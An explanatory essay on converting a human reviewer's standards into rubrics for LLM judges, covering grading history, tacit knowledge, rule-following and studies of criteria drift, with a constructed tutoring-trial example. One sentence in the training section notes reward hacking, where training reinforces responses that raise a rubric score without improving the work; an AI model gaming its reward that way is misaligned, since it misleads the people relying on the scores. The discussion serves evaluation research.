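# Turning reviewers' standards into rubrics for AI critics, and what is lost

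## What a rubric is and how an AI critic uses one

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, often with a weight for each criterion and a rule for combining them. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Since about 2023, developers of language models have done the same with the models' output, because much of it (medical advice, research summaries, long reports) has no single correct answer. Another language model usually applies the rubric, and papers call this model a judge, a grader or a verifier. The term "AI critic" covers all of these and means a language model that reads a piece of work and reports its faults, scores it or chooses between versions of it.

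A criterion is one property that a judge checks the work for. A standard is the level of quality that a reviewer requires, whether or not anyone has written it down. People use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech, but they need to be kept distinct here. The distinction comes from research on university grading. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) uses it to examine what happens when teachers break a judgement into parts.

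In a constructed example, sixty pupils at two schools use a tutoring program for six weeks. On a test at the end, they score an average of four points out of a hundred higher than sixty classmates who did not use it. A short report on the trial concludes that the program improves learning in secondary schools. A senior reviewer at the foundation that paid for the trial rejects the report with one remark: "the conclusion outruns the evidence." She objects to the gap between the report's evidence and its conclusion, since one test after six weeks at two schools is thin support for a claim about secondary schools in general. She accepts the numbers, and the report does state that the trial was brief. The foundation receives thousands of such reports, far more than she can read, and its staff want an AI critic to apply her standard to all of them.

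Her remark includes a criterion, how well the evidence supports the conclusion, but not the standard for meeting it. Every conclusion goes somewhat beyond its data, and she hasn't said how far is too far, so a colleague using the same criterion might have approved the report. Some of what she relies on may be tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state.

In holistic judgement, as Sadler describes it, the assessor notices whatever stands out while reading, forms an overall impression, and turns that impression directly into a grade. The assessor gives reasons afterwards, if at all. In analytic judgement, the assessor decides on each criterion separately and then combines the results into a grade, usually by a formula. Universities commonly use two kinds of analytic scheme. One is a list of criteria, each with a numerical scale and a weight. The other is a grid with a row for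 each criterion and a column for each level, where each cell describes work at that level. An assessor can also use written descriptions holistically, by choosing among paragraphs that each describe typical work at one grade.

Rubrics for language models often have finer criteria than the university grid. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric "atomic" when each criterion is a minimal statement that the work either satisfies or does not. They also want the criteria of any rubric to be explicit, organised, independent of one another, and checkable in a way that other judges can reproduce. Independence and reproducibility are design aims that a given rubric may not meet.

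### Marking scales before language models

American school reformers began to standardise essay marking in the early 1900s. According to *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment, Joseph Mayer Rice described in 1903 a method of sorting pupils' compositions into five piles, from excellent to failure, and later boasted that he could score 60 to 70 an hour. Reformers wanted faster marking, but they also distrusted teachers' marks, with some reason. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, recounts that marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points, and that 22 teachers failed a paper the pupil's own teacher had passed. Starch and Elliott then tried mathematics, expecting teachers to agree more, but found that they agreed less. One explanation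 they offered, according to Meadows and Billington, was that some teachers marked pupils down for untidy scripts while others ignored untidiness. If that is right, the teachers disagreed partly about which properties should count, and a written list of criteria can settle that part of the disagreement.

The first popular remedy, however, was a set of samples rather than a list. In 1912 Milo Hillegas published a scale made of graded compositions, and a teacher marked an essay by finding the sample closest to it in merit. Experts' votes set the distances between samples, with one unit of merit defined as a difference that 75 experts out of 100 would rank correctly. In *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, Thorndike wrote that an ordinary mark can be wrong in two ways. The teacher's personal scale may be wrong, and the teacher may misplace the essay on it. He argued that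 a scale built on the opinions of a hundred competent judges would remove the first error, and that with practice teachers would probably place essays more accurately too. But Franklin Johnson, an administrator, complained in 1913 that the scale could not measure content or originality, and compared using it to weighing things with a yardstick.

Analytic scales, which score elements of writing separately, followed in the 1920s. The best-known later one grew out of a study at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen from 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, who used their own standards. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between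 two readers was .31, where 1 would mean that their grades rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. More than half the variation was random or peculiar to one reader, but most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought", groups of readers who tended to reward the same things. On the resulting Diederich scale, readers scored ideas, form, style, mechanics and wording separately.

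Holistic scoring nevertheless remained common. A 1966 study showed that readers could reach good agreement on overall quality if they first discussed sample papers together, and Sadler dates universities' general move to analytic grading only to the mid-1990s. Advocates of analytic grading wanted grades to look less arbitrary and students to see the reasons for them. By 2016, according to a survey that *Following the "Breadcrumbs" from Committee to Classroom* cites, 76% of American faculty used rubrics to evaluate assignments, and only 29% of those had written their own. Most rubric users were therefore applying someone else's criteria, as an AI critic does.

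Teachers who shared criteria did not always give similar marks. When Brimi repeated the 1912 study with teachers from one school district, all trained in the same seven traits of writing, the 73 who marked out of 100 gave one essay scores from 50 to 96. Each teacher was supposed to build a rubric from the traits and choose the points for each, but some did not. The essay argued against abortion, so personal views may also have widened the spread. Even allowing for this, teachers who agreed on the traits had a lot of room to differ on the mark.

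Developers of language models also began with holistic judgments. They asked a strong model which of two answers was better, or asked for one overall score. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) were among the first to replace this with custom criteria, in *Prometheus*. They trained a critic that received an instruction, a response, a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The critic returned written feedback and then a score. The training data covered a thousand rubrics, with criteria as specific as whether a message was formal enough to send to one's boss. The researchers wrote 50 of the rubrics, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generated the rest from those.

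### How a critic applies a rubric

Current practice usually splits the work further. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a typical procedure, which its open-source software carries out. The critic receives the task, the work and a single criterion. It returns a verdict of "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation that cites evidence from the work. The software makes a separate call to the model for each criterion because, when a model judges several qualities at once, its verdict on one tends to influence its verdict on another, which research on human markers calls the halo effect. Several critics can judge the same criterion and vote, so three critics and ten criteria require thirty calls. The explanations help people audit the results, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may compose them after reaching its verdict, so they cannot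 replace human review.

A combination rule then turns the verdicts into one number. The usual rule is a normalised weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write in essentially this form:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria. The verdict c₁ is 1 if the work meets the first criterion and 0 if it does not, and w₁ is the weight the rubric's author gave that criterion. The other verdicts and weights are defined the same way. The numerator is the total weight of the criteria the work meets, and the denominator is the total weight of all the criteria. If the weights are positive, R runs from 0, when the work meets no criteria, to 1, when it meets all of them. Rubrics for different tasks have different numbers of criteria and different weights, so without the division a response to a task with twenty criteria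 could outscore a better response to a task with seven.

Suppose the foundation's staff write a first rubric for trial reports. They borrow the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, and the critic returns these verdicts on the tutoring report:

| Criterion (constructed) | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives the number of pupils and schools | 0.7 | met (1) |
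| The report names at least one limitation of the trial | 0.7 | met (1) |
| The results support the conclusion | 1.0 | unmet (0) |
| The prose is clear | 0.3 | met (1) |

The score is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.3) / 2.7, or about 0.63. The critic found the same fault as the reviewer, but the report still gets nearly two thirds of the available credit because minor merits can make up for a decisive fault in a weighted sum. Other combination rules avoid this, for instance by failing the report if one criterion is unmet.

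The score also depends on smaller choices, such as how the software handles "cannot assess" answers and criteria that describe faults. Rao and Callison-Burch offer four options for a "cannot assess" answer: leave the criterion out, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. If the critic gives this answer on the third criterion and the software leaves the criterion out, its weight is also removed from the denominator, and the tutoring report scores 1.7 / 1.7, a perfect 1. In *Autorubric*, a criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, which reduces the numerator. The denominator includes only the positive weights, and the software raises any negative score to 0. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase faults as things avoided ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that every weight stays positive.

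### Why developers want rubrics

In mathematics and programming, a short piece of code can often check an answer by comparing it with the known solution or running a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the formula covers this case as a rubric with one criterion, "matches the correct answer", and a weight of 1. Most professional writing has no single correct answer to compare against. Two good reports on the same trial may have almost no sentences in common, so no stored answer would match both.

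A critic can give a single overall score without an answer key, but the author of a report can't learn what to fix from a 6 out of 10, and a model's developer can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the prose clumsy. Reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people prefer overall, also tend to wrongly reward length and formatting. If the critic gives a separate verdict on each criterion, a developer can see which ones a system keeps failing and measure how reliable the critic is on each.

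Rubrics also help because experts are scarce. A physician writes criteria for a medical question once, and a critic can apply them to any number of answers. But writing the criteria is expensive. Gunjal and colleagues found so few expert-written rubrics for their training data that they had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer in place of an expert.

Developers use finished rubrics to evaluate models and to train them. HealthBench evaluates models on 5,000 clinical conversations, scoring them against criteria that physicians wrote. In training, the score is the reward. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write sixteen responses to each question, had a critic score each response using the rubric, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. On HealthBench, their best variant achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over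 training on a critic's plain 1-to-10 score. Some of that gain may reflect skill at meeting rubrics, since HealthBench also scores by rubric, but the same method gained up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use one. Flaws in a rubric matter more in training than in evaluation, because training can reinforce responses that raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

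### Consistent application and the right criteria

AI critics can differ in how they apply the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge answers from three AI research assistants to 65 questions, using 931 yes-or-no criteria that AI researchers had written. The two critics gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.53. The critics disagreed on 14–15% of the criteria about listing items or about depth, and on 27.9% of those that called for critical analysis. "The results support the conclusion" calls for critical analysis, so the foundation's critic will probably be least consistent on the kind of criterion the reviewer cares about most.

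Agreement between judges who use the same rubric does not show whether its criteria capture the standard. Kim and colleagues reported a high correlation (0.897) between their critic's scores and those of human evaluators, but the evaluators used the same rubrics as the critic. If a rubric omitted something important, both would have missed it.

Sadler argues that if assessors graded every student work both holistically and analytically, many works would receive two different grades even if the assessors never made a mistake. A fixed list of criteria, he says, often misses special characteristics that a well-conducted reading of the whole would catch. He grants that it is hard to say what the "true" grade of an essay could be, which makes the claim difficult to test. If he is right, a more reliable critic would not bring the foundation closer to its reviewer's standard. For example, ten critics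 could return the same four verdicts on the tutoring report and the same score of 0.63, and the reviewer would still reject it.

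## Which standards can be put into words

Before the foundation's staff write any criteria, they have to decide which parts of the reviewer's standard can go in a rubric. They can simply state some parts, such as those about the number of schools in a trial, which anyone can count. Other parts make sense only with examples. A newcomer learns little from the word "overstated" until he has seen some conclusions that the reviewer rejected and some that she let through. She may also be unable to state some parts that affect her decisions.

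This sorting has to come first because mistakes in it are hard to notice afterwards. A critic will return a verdict on almost any criterion. Suppose the staff can't put the reviewer's objection into words, so they write "names at least one limitation" instead. The tutoring report will meet that criterion, and nothing in the output will show that the rubric leaves out her objection.

### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

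The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills. Polanyi can say that he knows how to ride a bicycle, but that doesn't mean he can say how he keeps his balance. He explains this by distinguishing focal awareness, which people have of what they attend to, from subsidiary awareness, which they have of what they rely on while attending to something else. Someone reading a letter attends to its meaning and relies on the shapes of the words, and may not notice the typeface. Polanyi argues that people can say what they know focally, but may be unsure or entirely ignorant of what they know only by relying on it.

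He also claims that when we focus wholly on one particular, we destroy the meaning it had as part of the whole. Suppose the reviewer's impression of the tutoring report rests partly on a confident verb in its summary and partly on the remark about the trial's length coming a page after the conclusion. If a colleague showed her the verb alone, she would probably see nothing wrong with it. A critic that judges one criterion at a time runs a similar risk, but a smaller one, because it receives the whole report for every verdict.

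How much of her standard this puts out of reach depends on what counts as telling. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". According to *tacit knowledge* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, this describes tacit knowledge only negatively, as whatever can't be told in some suitable sense of the word. Much knowledge is tacit if telling means giving a definition, but less is if pointing to a report and saying "like this one" also counts. The foundation doesn't particularly need definitions, so it can use the broader sense.

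Someone else may be able to state what an expert can't. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi himself stated the rule that keeps a bicycle upright, which relates the curve the rider steers to the bicycle's tilt and speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not help them ride, but an engineer could use it. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, makes a similar point by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from being stated. People could describe the first kind but haven't. The second lies in their bodies and brains, where researchers could in principle work it out. The third belongs to a whole community, like the sense of how to use a language properly, and no one yet knows how to put it into words.

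In the 1980s, developers at the Japanese firm Matsushita were building a bread-making machine but could not work out how to mechanise kneading. One of them, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the engineers had a prototype that did the same. Most of what the baker knew was presumably never passed on, but the part the engineers needed could be put into words.

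The reviewer has probably never had a reason to explain some parts of her standard, and an afternoon's interview might bring those out. Other parts might show up as a pattern in her past decisions, even if she couldn't describe it. Her sense of what researchers in her field can reasonably claim from a small trial looks more like knowledge her community shares, and it will be the hardest part to write down.

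### Why every rule needs judgement

Immanuel Kant's argument leads to a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. He defined judgement as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). In the same part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that rules could not teach this capacity. A rule about how to apply rules is itself a rule, so anyone who used it would need judgement to apply it.

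Suppose the foundation's rule is that a conclusion must not go beyond the evidence. Someone has to decide whether "improves learning in secondary schools" goes beyond a trial at two schools. The staff could add that a claim about schools in general needs a representative sample, but then someone has to decide whether a sample is representative. They could define a representative sample as at least twenty schools chosen at random, but if half of those schools refuse to take part, someone has to decide whether the rest still qualify.

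Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a sharper version of the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to write out a series by adding two each time. He does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Explaining again may not help, because he could take the new explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule can't always mean interpreting it, and that at some point people just act as their training and the practice around them have taught them to.

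If these arguments are right, no rubric's wording settles every case to which someone might apply it. That doesn't make rubrics useless. The regress applies as much to "the report gives the number of pupils" as to "the results support the conclusion". Someone has to judge whether "about sixty" is a number of pupils, but two readers will almost always agree. The regress doesn't show which criteria will cause trouble in practice. That takes figures like Rao and Callison-Burch's, whose two critics disagreed about twice as often on criteria that called for critical analysis as on criteria about listing items.

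The argument also doesn't show that a language model can't apply a rule. It shows that a further rule can't supply all the judgement, but training might supply some. Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgement, and remarked that a doctor or a judge can know many excellent rules and still apply them badly. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing applies many phrases much as people do. The foundation's difficulty is that its critic may agree with the reviewer on every case so far and then, like Wittgenstein's pupil, apply the rule differently to new ones.

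### Six observations about grading

Philosophical arguments can't show how much a particular rubric leaves out. Sadler approached that question through six observations about what happens when university teachers grade by preset criteria, which students receive with the assignment.

Sadler observes that teachers who are supposed to grade analytically actually form a view of the whole work while noting particular features. They then report that view through the listed criteria and discard whatever the criteria don't cover. Experienced teachers also notice that an essay can seem brilliant without being outstanding on each criterion, or seem mediocre despite doing well on all of them. Many trust their overall impression more, so they adjust the criterion scores until the total agrees with it. Sometimes they can trace the mismatch to a feature that turned out to be crucial but isn't on the list.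 They can't openly count it, because by publishing the list they have in effect promised students to use nothing else.

Sadler also observes that criteria which looked distinct on paper tend to overlap during marking, so that after scoring the first few, teachers seem to have little left to add. Teachers who set the same kind of assignment use different lists of criteria, and few people ask whether one list is better than another. Two teachers also often agree on the overall grade but differ substantially on the separate criteria. This should worry developers who use an AI critic's separate verdicts to find out what a system does badly, because those verdicts can be wrong even when the overall score is accurate.

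Sadler drew these observations from conversations with academics, not from a controlled study. Some colleagues recognised a pattern immediately, while others recognised it only after he had described it in detail or when it later came up in their own marking. People who have just heard a detailed description may find it too easily in their own experience. The conversations are reasonable evidence that these things happen to some teachers in many subjects, but they can't show how often.

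### What a list of criteria leaves out

Sadler's explanation begins with what he calls the sampling effect. Published lists of criteria for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 items, but he once collected more than 50 criteria from such lists and could have kept going. Any list of manageable size is therefore a sample that omits most of the criteria someone might reasonably use, and some essays will have important features it leaves out.

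An AI critic weakens part of this argument. A teacher can't keep fifty criteria in mind while reading, but software can give a critic each criterion in a separate call. Sadler argues that a longer list doesn't solve the basic problem, because dividing a judgement more finely makes it harder to put back together. A long list can also miss something that matters in only one case. If the company that sells the tutoring program had also written the test, the reviewer would object immediately, though she might never have thought to list that problem. Sadler quotes a 1968 book on teaching by M. S. Marshall, who rejected prepared lists because only one or two of the qualities would fit and "important occasional ones would be missing".

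Criteria also overlap. Anyone can measure an essay's length, but the meanings of "coherence" and "structure" depend on the context and the reader, and one may include much of the other. Martin Johnson (2008), in *Holistic judgement of a borderline vocationally related portfolio*, found this overlap among assessors of a British qualification in health and social care. Under the grade descriptions, a pass required information organised "appropriately", and a merit required information that was "clear, accurate and detailed". Some assessors found these hard to separate, since organising information appropriately might already involve making it clear and accurate.

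When no existing word fits a criterion, Sadler says, people stretch one, borrow one from another language or use a metaphor, as the reviewer did when she said that the conclusion "outruns" the evidence. Sadler believes that some criteria may be impossible to articulate even in principle, and that people learn them only by sharing experience with someone who already has them. He gives no example, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a criterion can't be put into words, since someone might still find a good phrase for it.

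Sadler calls it "indeterminacy" when a fixed list and a combination rule can't produce a fully valid grade for every work, however carefully people apply them. He distinguishes this from uncertainty, ambiguity and lack of clarity, which the right information could resolve. If two critics read "limitation" differently, the staff can explain what they meant. But if the list omits the fact that makes a report misleading, explaining the existing items won't help, and the staff have to change the list or the procedure. They can add the missing item, but the next report may be misleading because of a different fact that the list still omits.

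Unclear wording can also be hard to fix. In *‘You can see the quality in front of your eyes’*, Bloxham recalls Sadler's 1987 argument that more detailed language can't turn a fuzzy standard into a sharp one. If "exceeds the evidence" becomes "substantially exceeds the evidence", a reader still has to know what the reviewer would call substantial. Showing this may require a set of cases.

### Studies of markers at work

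Researchers have tried to check this kind of account by recording what markers say as they grade. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve volunteer lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each graded two assignments by their own students. Six of them trained teachers, and the others taught history, English literature, business studies or performing arts. The researchers transcribed the recordings and coded them by theme.

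In almost every case the lecturer seemed to reach the mark holistically. No one gave marks for separate elements and added them up. Typically a lecturer noticed certain features, placed the essay in a broad band such as upper second class, and then either settled on a mark quickly or spent some time checking and refining it. Seven of the twelve lecturers mentioned criteria aloud, mostly while checking the mark. Four had no written criteria or grade descriptions with them, and two more had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. Only one read the criteria before starting. Of the six who used the documents, five were teacher trainers, perhaps because schools put more emphasis on marking by criteria.

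The written criteria still helped with some grading decisions. One lecturer who had thought an essay was an upper second began to wonder whether it was a first, and turned to the faculty's grid to decide. Bloxham and colleagues take this as a sign that lecturers were using the criteria to refine a hunch, though some also used them to defend a decision they had already made.

When lecturers did consult criteria while reading, they tended to check whether the student had included something, and paid less attention to how well the student had done it. One ticked off a student's reasons for choosing the Vikings as a lesson topic because the criteria asked for reasons. In effect, these lecturers were using presence-based criteria, which a work meets by including something, whatever its quality. The tutoring report likewise met the foundation's criterion about limitations by mentioning that the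 trial was short.

What lecturers say while thinking aloud is limited evidence of how they grade. A lecturer who never mentions the criteria may know them by heart. Bloxham and colleagues cite an experiment in which thinking aloud made people worse at recognising deep similarities between stories and drew their attention to surface features, although researchers studying school examiners claimed that it had no significant effect on grades. The lecturers also commented regularly on apostrophes, italics and referencing, which seldom seemed to affect the mark much. The study's twelve volunteers, mostly from the humanities and teacher education, can't represent university markers in general. Its most secure result is that conscientious lecturers can grade with confidence without working through a list.

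Waterman, Wilson and Hugh-Jones (*Accessing and Understanding the Tacit Dimensions of Assessment*, 2009) looked for influences on marking that the official criteria didn't mention. They collected 20 questionnaire responses, then had eight psychology assessors think aloud while marking an undergraduate essay and giving feedback on it. Novice and experienced markers paid attention to similar features. With only eight assessors, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that experience may affect what markers conclude from a feature more than whether they notice it.

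Johnson's study fits that suggestion. He asked six assessors how grade descriptions resembled and differed from one another, which produced 131 distinctions. The most senior assessor named far more than the others, an average of 7.8 for each assessment objective against about 5, but found it hard to say how they separated one grade from the next. In the terms used here, the senior assessor could name many criteria but had trouble stating the standard. The foundation should expect the same of its reviewer, who may list many things she looks for and still be unable to say how much of each is enough.

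### Errors in holistic marking

The impression a rubric replaces may itself be inaccurate. Sadler concedes that the holistic marking of the past had serious faults, which researchers have documented since the 1920s. Tired, bored or careless markers give marks that vary at random. A mediocre essay may get a lower mark after a run of excellent ones than it would have got on its own, which is an order effect. Markers can become steadily more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. Their judgement may also reflect a student's race or gender. Knowing that a student is diligent can raise the mark, which Sadler counts as a halo effect.

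Holistic markers also disagree with one another. In Johnson's study, six assessors marked holistically, choosing the best-fitting grade for each objective, and the most severe never gave the same grade as three of the others. Most of the research Johnson reviews finds that markers agree more closely when they score several dimensions separately. He cites the psychologist Donald Laming's explanation that adding up separate signs is more accurate than forming an overall judgement because it rests on arithmetic.

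So some of what a rubric removes from a reviewer's judgement is error, which the foundation should be glad to lose. An AI critic removes more error because it doesn't get bored and, if the software starts a fresh call for every report, can't carry over an impression from the previous one. But each criterion still requires a small judgement, and Sadler sees little reason to think small judgements escape the biases that affect large ones.

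Markers' errors are also hard to separate from their skill. Two thirds of the lecturers in the think-aloud study compared essays with one another as they marked. One decided after reading a second, weaker essay that he had marked the first too low, and changed the marks to widen the gap. This broke the official rules, which required lecturers to judge each essay against the criteria alone. But Bloxham and colleagues argue that written criteria are meaningful to markers only because they have built up a sense of the standard from other students' work. The comparisons that cause order effects may also be how markers learn what "good" means. An AI critic that sees each report in isolation avoids order effects, but it has nothing to compare the report with unless the staff provide it.

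Some researchers object to the word "error". Bloxham quotes Suellen Shay, who studies assessment in South African universities and thinks markers inevitably differ because they have different perspectives. That can't be true of all the differences, since some come from tiredness. The foundation can roughly separate the two kinds by giving the reviewer some of her old reports again, with her earlier verdicts hidden. If she reverses herself and can't say what changed, the difference is probably noise, and a rubric need not preserve it. The rubric has probably lost something if she gives the same verdict twice and it differs from the rubric's.

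### Sorting the reviewer's standard

In this invented version, the staff have talked to the reviewer about the tutoring report and a few others, so they can now break the remark "the conclusion outruns the evidence" into parts.

| Part of the standard | How far words go | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report says how many pupils and schools took part, and for how long | Can be stated | Readers can look it up and will rarely disagree |
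| The conclusion covers more schools or outcomes than the trial did | Can be stated | "Secondary schools" is wider than two schools, and "learning" is wider than one test |
| The gap between evidence and conclusion is too large | Needs examples | Only cases show where she draws the line |
| The conclusion takes the trial's limitations into account | Needs examples | The tutoring report mentions its length, then concludes as if the trial had been long |
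| The report as a whole leaves a false impression | May resist statement | It depends on emphasis, order and tone together |
| Something unforeseen undermines the trial | Cannot be listed in advance | She can state it once she has seen it |

The parts of a standard that can be put into words are useful. A critic that reliably spots conclusions covering more than the trial did can identify the right place to look, even though it can't yet tell which gaps are acceptable. If the foundation rejected every report with such a gap, it would reject many that the reviewer accepts.

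To find out how large a gap she accepts, the staff could show her several conclusions drawn from the same trial. Suppose she accepts "pupils who used the program scored higher on one test at these two schools" and rejects "the program improves learning in secondary schools". She hesitates over "the program may help similar pupils elsewhere", but accepts it once the report adds that nobody has tested this. A colleague would learn more about her standard from these verdicts than from a word like "proportionate", but still couldn't be sure what she would say about a trial at forty schools.

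The placements in the table are provisional. The false impression might come mostly from summaries that leave out the limitations. If so, the staff could put that part into words. Until then, they should not invent a criterion to fill the gap. When she rejects a report that meets every written criterion and can't say why, they can keep the report and her verdict on file. After a dozen such cases, someone else may notice what the reports have in common.

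## Getting criteria from experts, from samples of work and from models

The foundation's staff now know roughly which parts of the reviewer's standard they can put into words, but they still have no criteria to give the critic. They could ask the reviewer for some, watch her grade, study her past decisions or have a language model write them.

| Source | Procedure | Main cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
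| An expert, before seeing any work | She says what a good report needs | Some expert time for each kind of task | She leaves out what she takes for granted or has never met |
| An expert grading samples | She grades reports and explains each grade | More expert time, often over several rounds | The criteria fit those samples too closely |
| Past preferences | Someone compares preferred versions with rejected ones | Little, if the foundation kept records | Some differences had nothing to do with the decision |
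| A language model | It writes criteria from the task, sometimes with other material | Almost no expert time | The criteria are generic and miss unstated requirements |

Most real procedures mix these sources. A model may draft a list, for example, and an expert correct it.

### Asking experts before they see any work

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria from ten experts, ten lay users and five language models. Half the experts were dietitians and half were maths teachers, and the lay users had all received dietary or maths help. Each person wrote criteria for three tasks in one field, such as giving dietary advice to a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint to a pupil stuck on an equation. They spent about ten minutes on each task writing criteria from its description alone. Then they read three model-written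 answers and spent about fifteen minutes adding and revising criteria.

The experts' first criteria often contained knowledge that the task description lacked. For a task about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wrote that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. One of the models wrote that the explanation should include "a detailed assessment and potential impact of added sugars". Unlike the dietitian's criterion, this names a topic without setting a standard, so an answer could meet it by discussing sugar at length and then recommending the wrong cereal.

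But the experts left things out too. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. They had presumably expected any answer to be clear. Lay users thought of clarity and layout earlier, and also asked for practical details such as whether the food would fit their budget.

Follow-up questions can bring out some of what an expert omits. Suppose a member of the foundation's staff asks the reviewer which words in the tutoring report's conclusion go too far. She picks "secondary schools", as he expected, and also "improves". When he asks what is wrong with "improves", she says she can't tell from the report who decided which pupils would use the program. If they volunteered, they may have been keener than their classmates and might have scored higher anyway. She hadn't mentioned this when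 she rejected the report. He asks what trial would have justified the conclusion as written, and she describes one with many more schools, a full school year and pupils assigned to the program by lot.

Her answers give the staff two candidate criteria:

- The conclusion says that the program caused the gain only if the trial assigned pupils by lot or ruled out other explanations in some other way.
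- The conclusion covers only schools like those in the trial, or says that nobody has tested the program elsewhere.

Asking the reviewer about particular words, and about what would change her mind, probably works better than asking for her general criteria, because she can answer by looking at the report. But this interview covered only one report, so faults that the report doesn't have were unlikely to come up.

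### Criteria drift

Grading more reports would show her more faults, but it might also change her criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports such changes among people who build applications on language models. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a model's output. GPT-4 first suggests criteria, and the developer can edit them, delete them or add others. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an AI critic. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

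Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They worked with 100 tweets. For each tweet, a model had listed up to three well-known people or things it mentioned, with a sentence about each. Two participants graded some outputs before looking at any criteria, six started from GPT-4's suggestions, and one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any list containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more lists, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues named this kind of change "criteria drift".

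They explain it as circular, because people need criteria to grade but find out what their criteria are by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more.

Sometimes grading showed that a criterion had two meanings. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the lists. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not list Nike at all. Another accepted Nike in the list as long as the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant could state the stricter rule only after grading several outputs.

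Grades can also hide drift in a reviewer's standards. One participant twice admitted to marking an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. If the foundation's reviewer did this, her verdicts would look steady, but some would follow a rule she had given up. The staff should let her change old verdicts, as several participants did.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even if people had more time. They compare graders to courts, which keep refining their rules as new cases arrive. A 40-minute session is too short to test that. The study also recruited its participants through a Twitter post asking for people interested in checking AI critics, so it can't show how common drift is. However, Szymanski and colleagues also found drift in people with quite different jobs.

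### Drift or overfitting

Szymanski and colleagues are less sure that drift is always a reviewer discovering what she wants. They suggest that people who write criteria after reading a few samples may be doing something like overfitting, which is when a machine learning model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new.

Their evidence is that after reading the same three answers, the experts, lay users and models wrote more similar criteria, which were often about features those answers happened to have. One answer began by saying that a food was a poor choice for the user, and an expert then wrote that an answer should say this right away. She may have recognised something she had always valued, or just liked that answer.

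A criterion can come from a sample without overfitting to it. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and "carb cycling", a dietitian added that answers should not include either. She presumably already knew that these diets could do harm, and reading the answer only reminded her to say so. So the staff can't tell whether a criterion overfits by checking whether the reviewer added it before or after seeing the samples. Szymanski and colleagues raise the question but don't offer a test.

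The staff could test the revisions by applying the reviewer's original and revised lists to reports she hasn't seen, then comparing the results with her overall verdicts on those reports. If the revised list matches her verdicts better than the original does on the reports that prompted the revisions, but not on the new ones, the revisions were overfitted.

This would not catch the participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns. More output from the same model would probably contain the same fault, and they would forgive it again. They may have lowered their standard to what the model could achieve. To find out, researchers could show weak samples to one group of reviewers and strong samples to another. If both groups add the same criterion, they probably cared about it all along. If each group requires about what its own samples achieve, the samples have set the standard. The foundation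 has only one reviewer, but the staff could show her strong reports after a run of weak ones and see whether she tightens the criteria she had relaxed.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria first and then, if there is money for a second round, read samples slowly and note errors and omissions instead of giving quick grades. Nobody has yet tried this procedure, and the researchers did not test whether criteria from any of their three groups lead to better scores.

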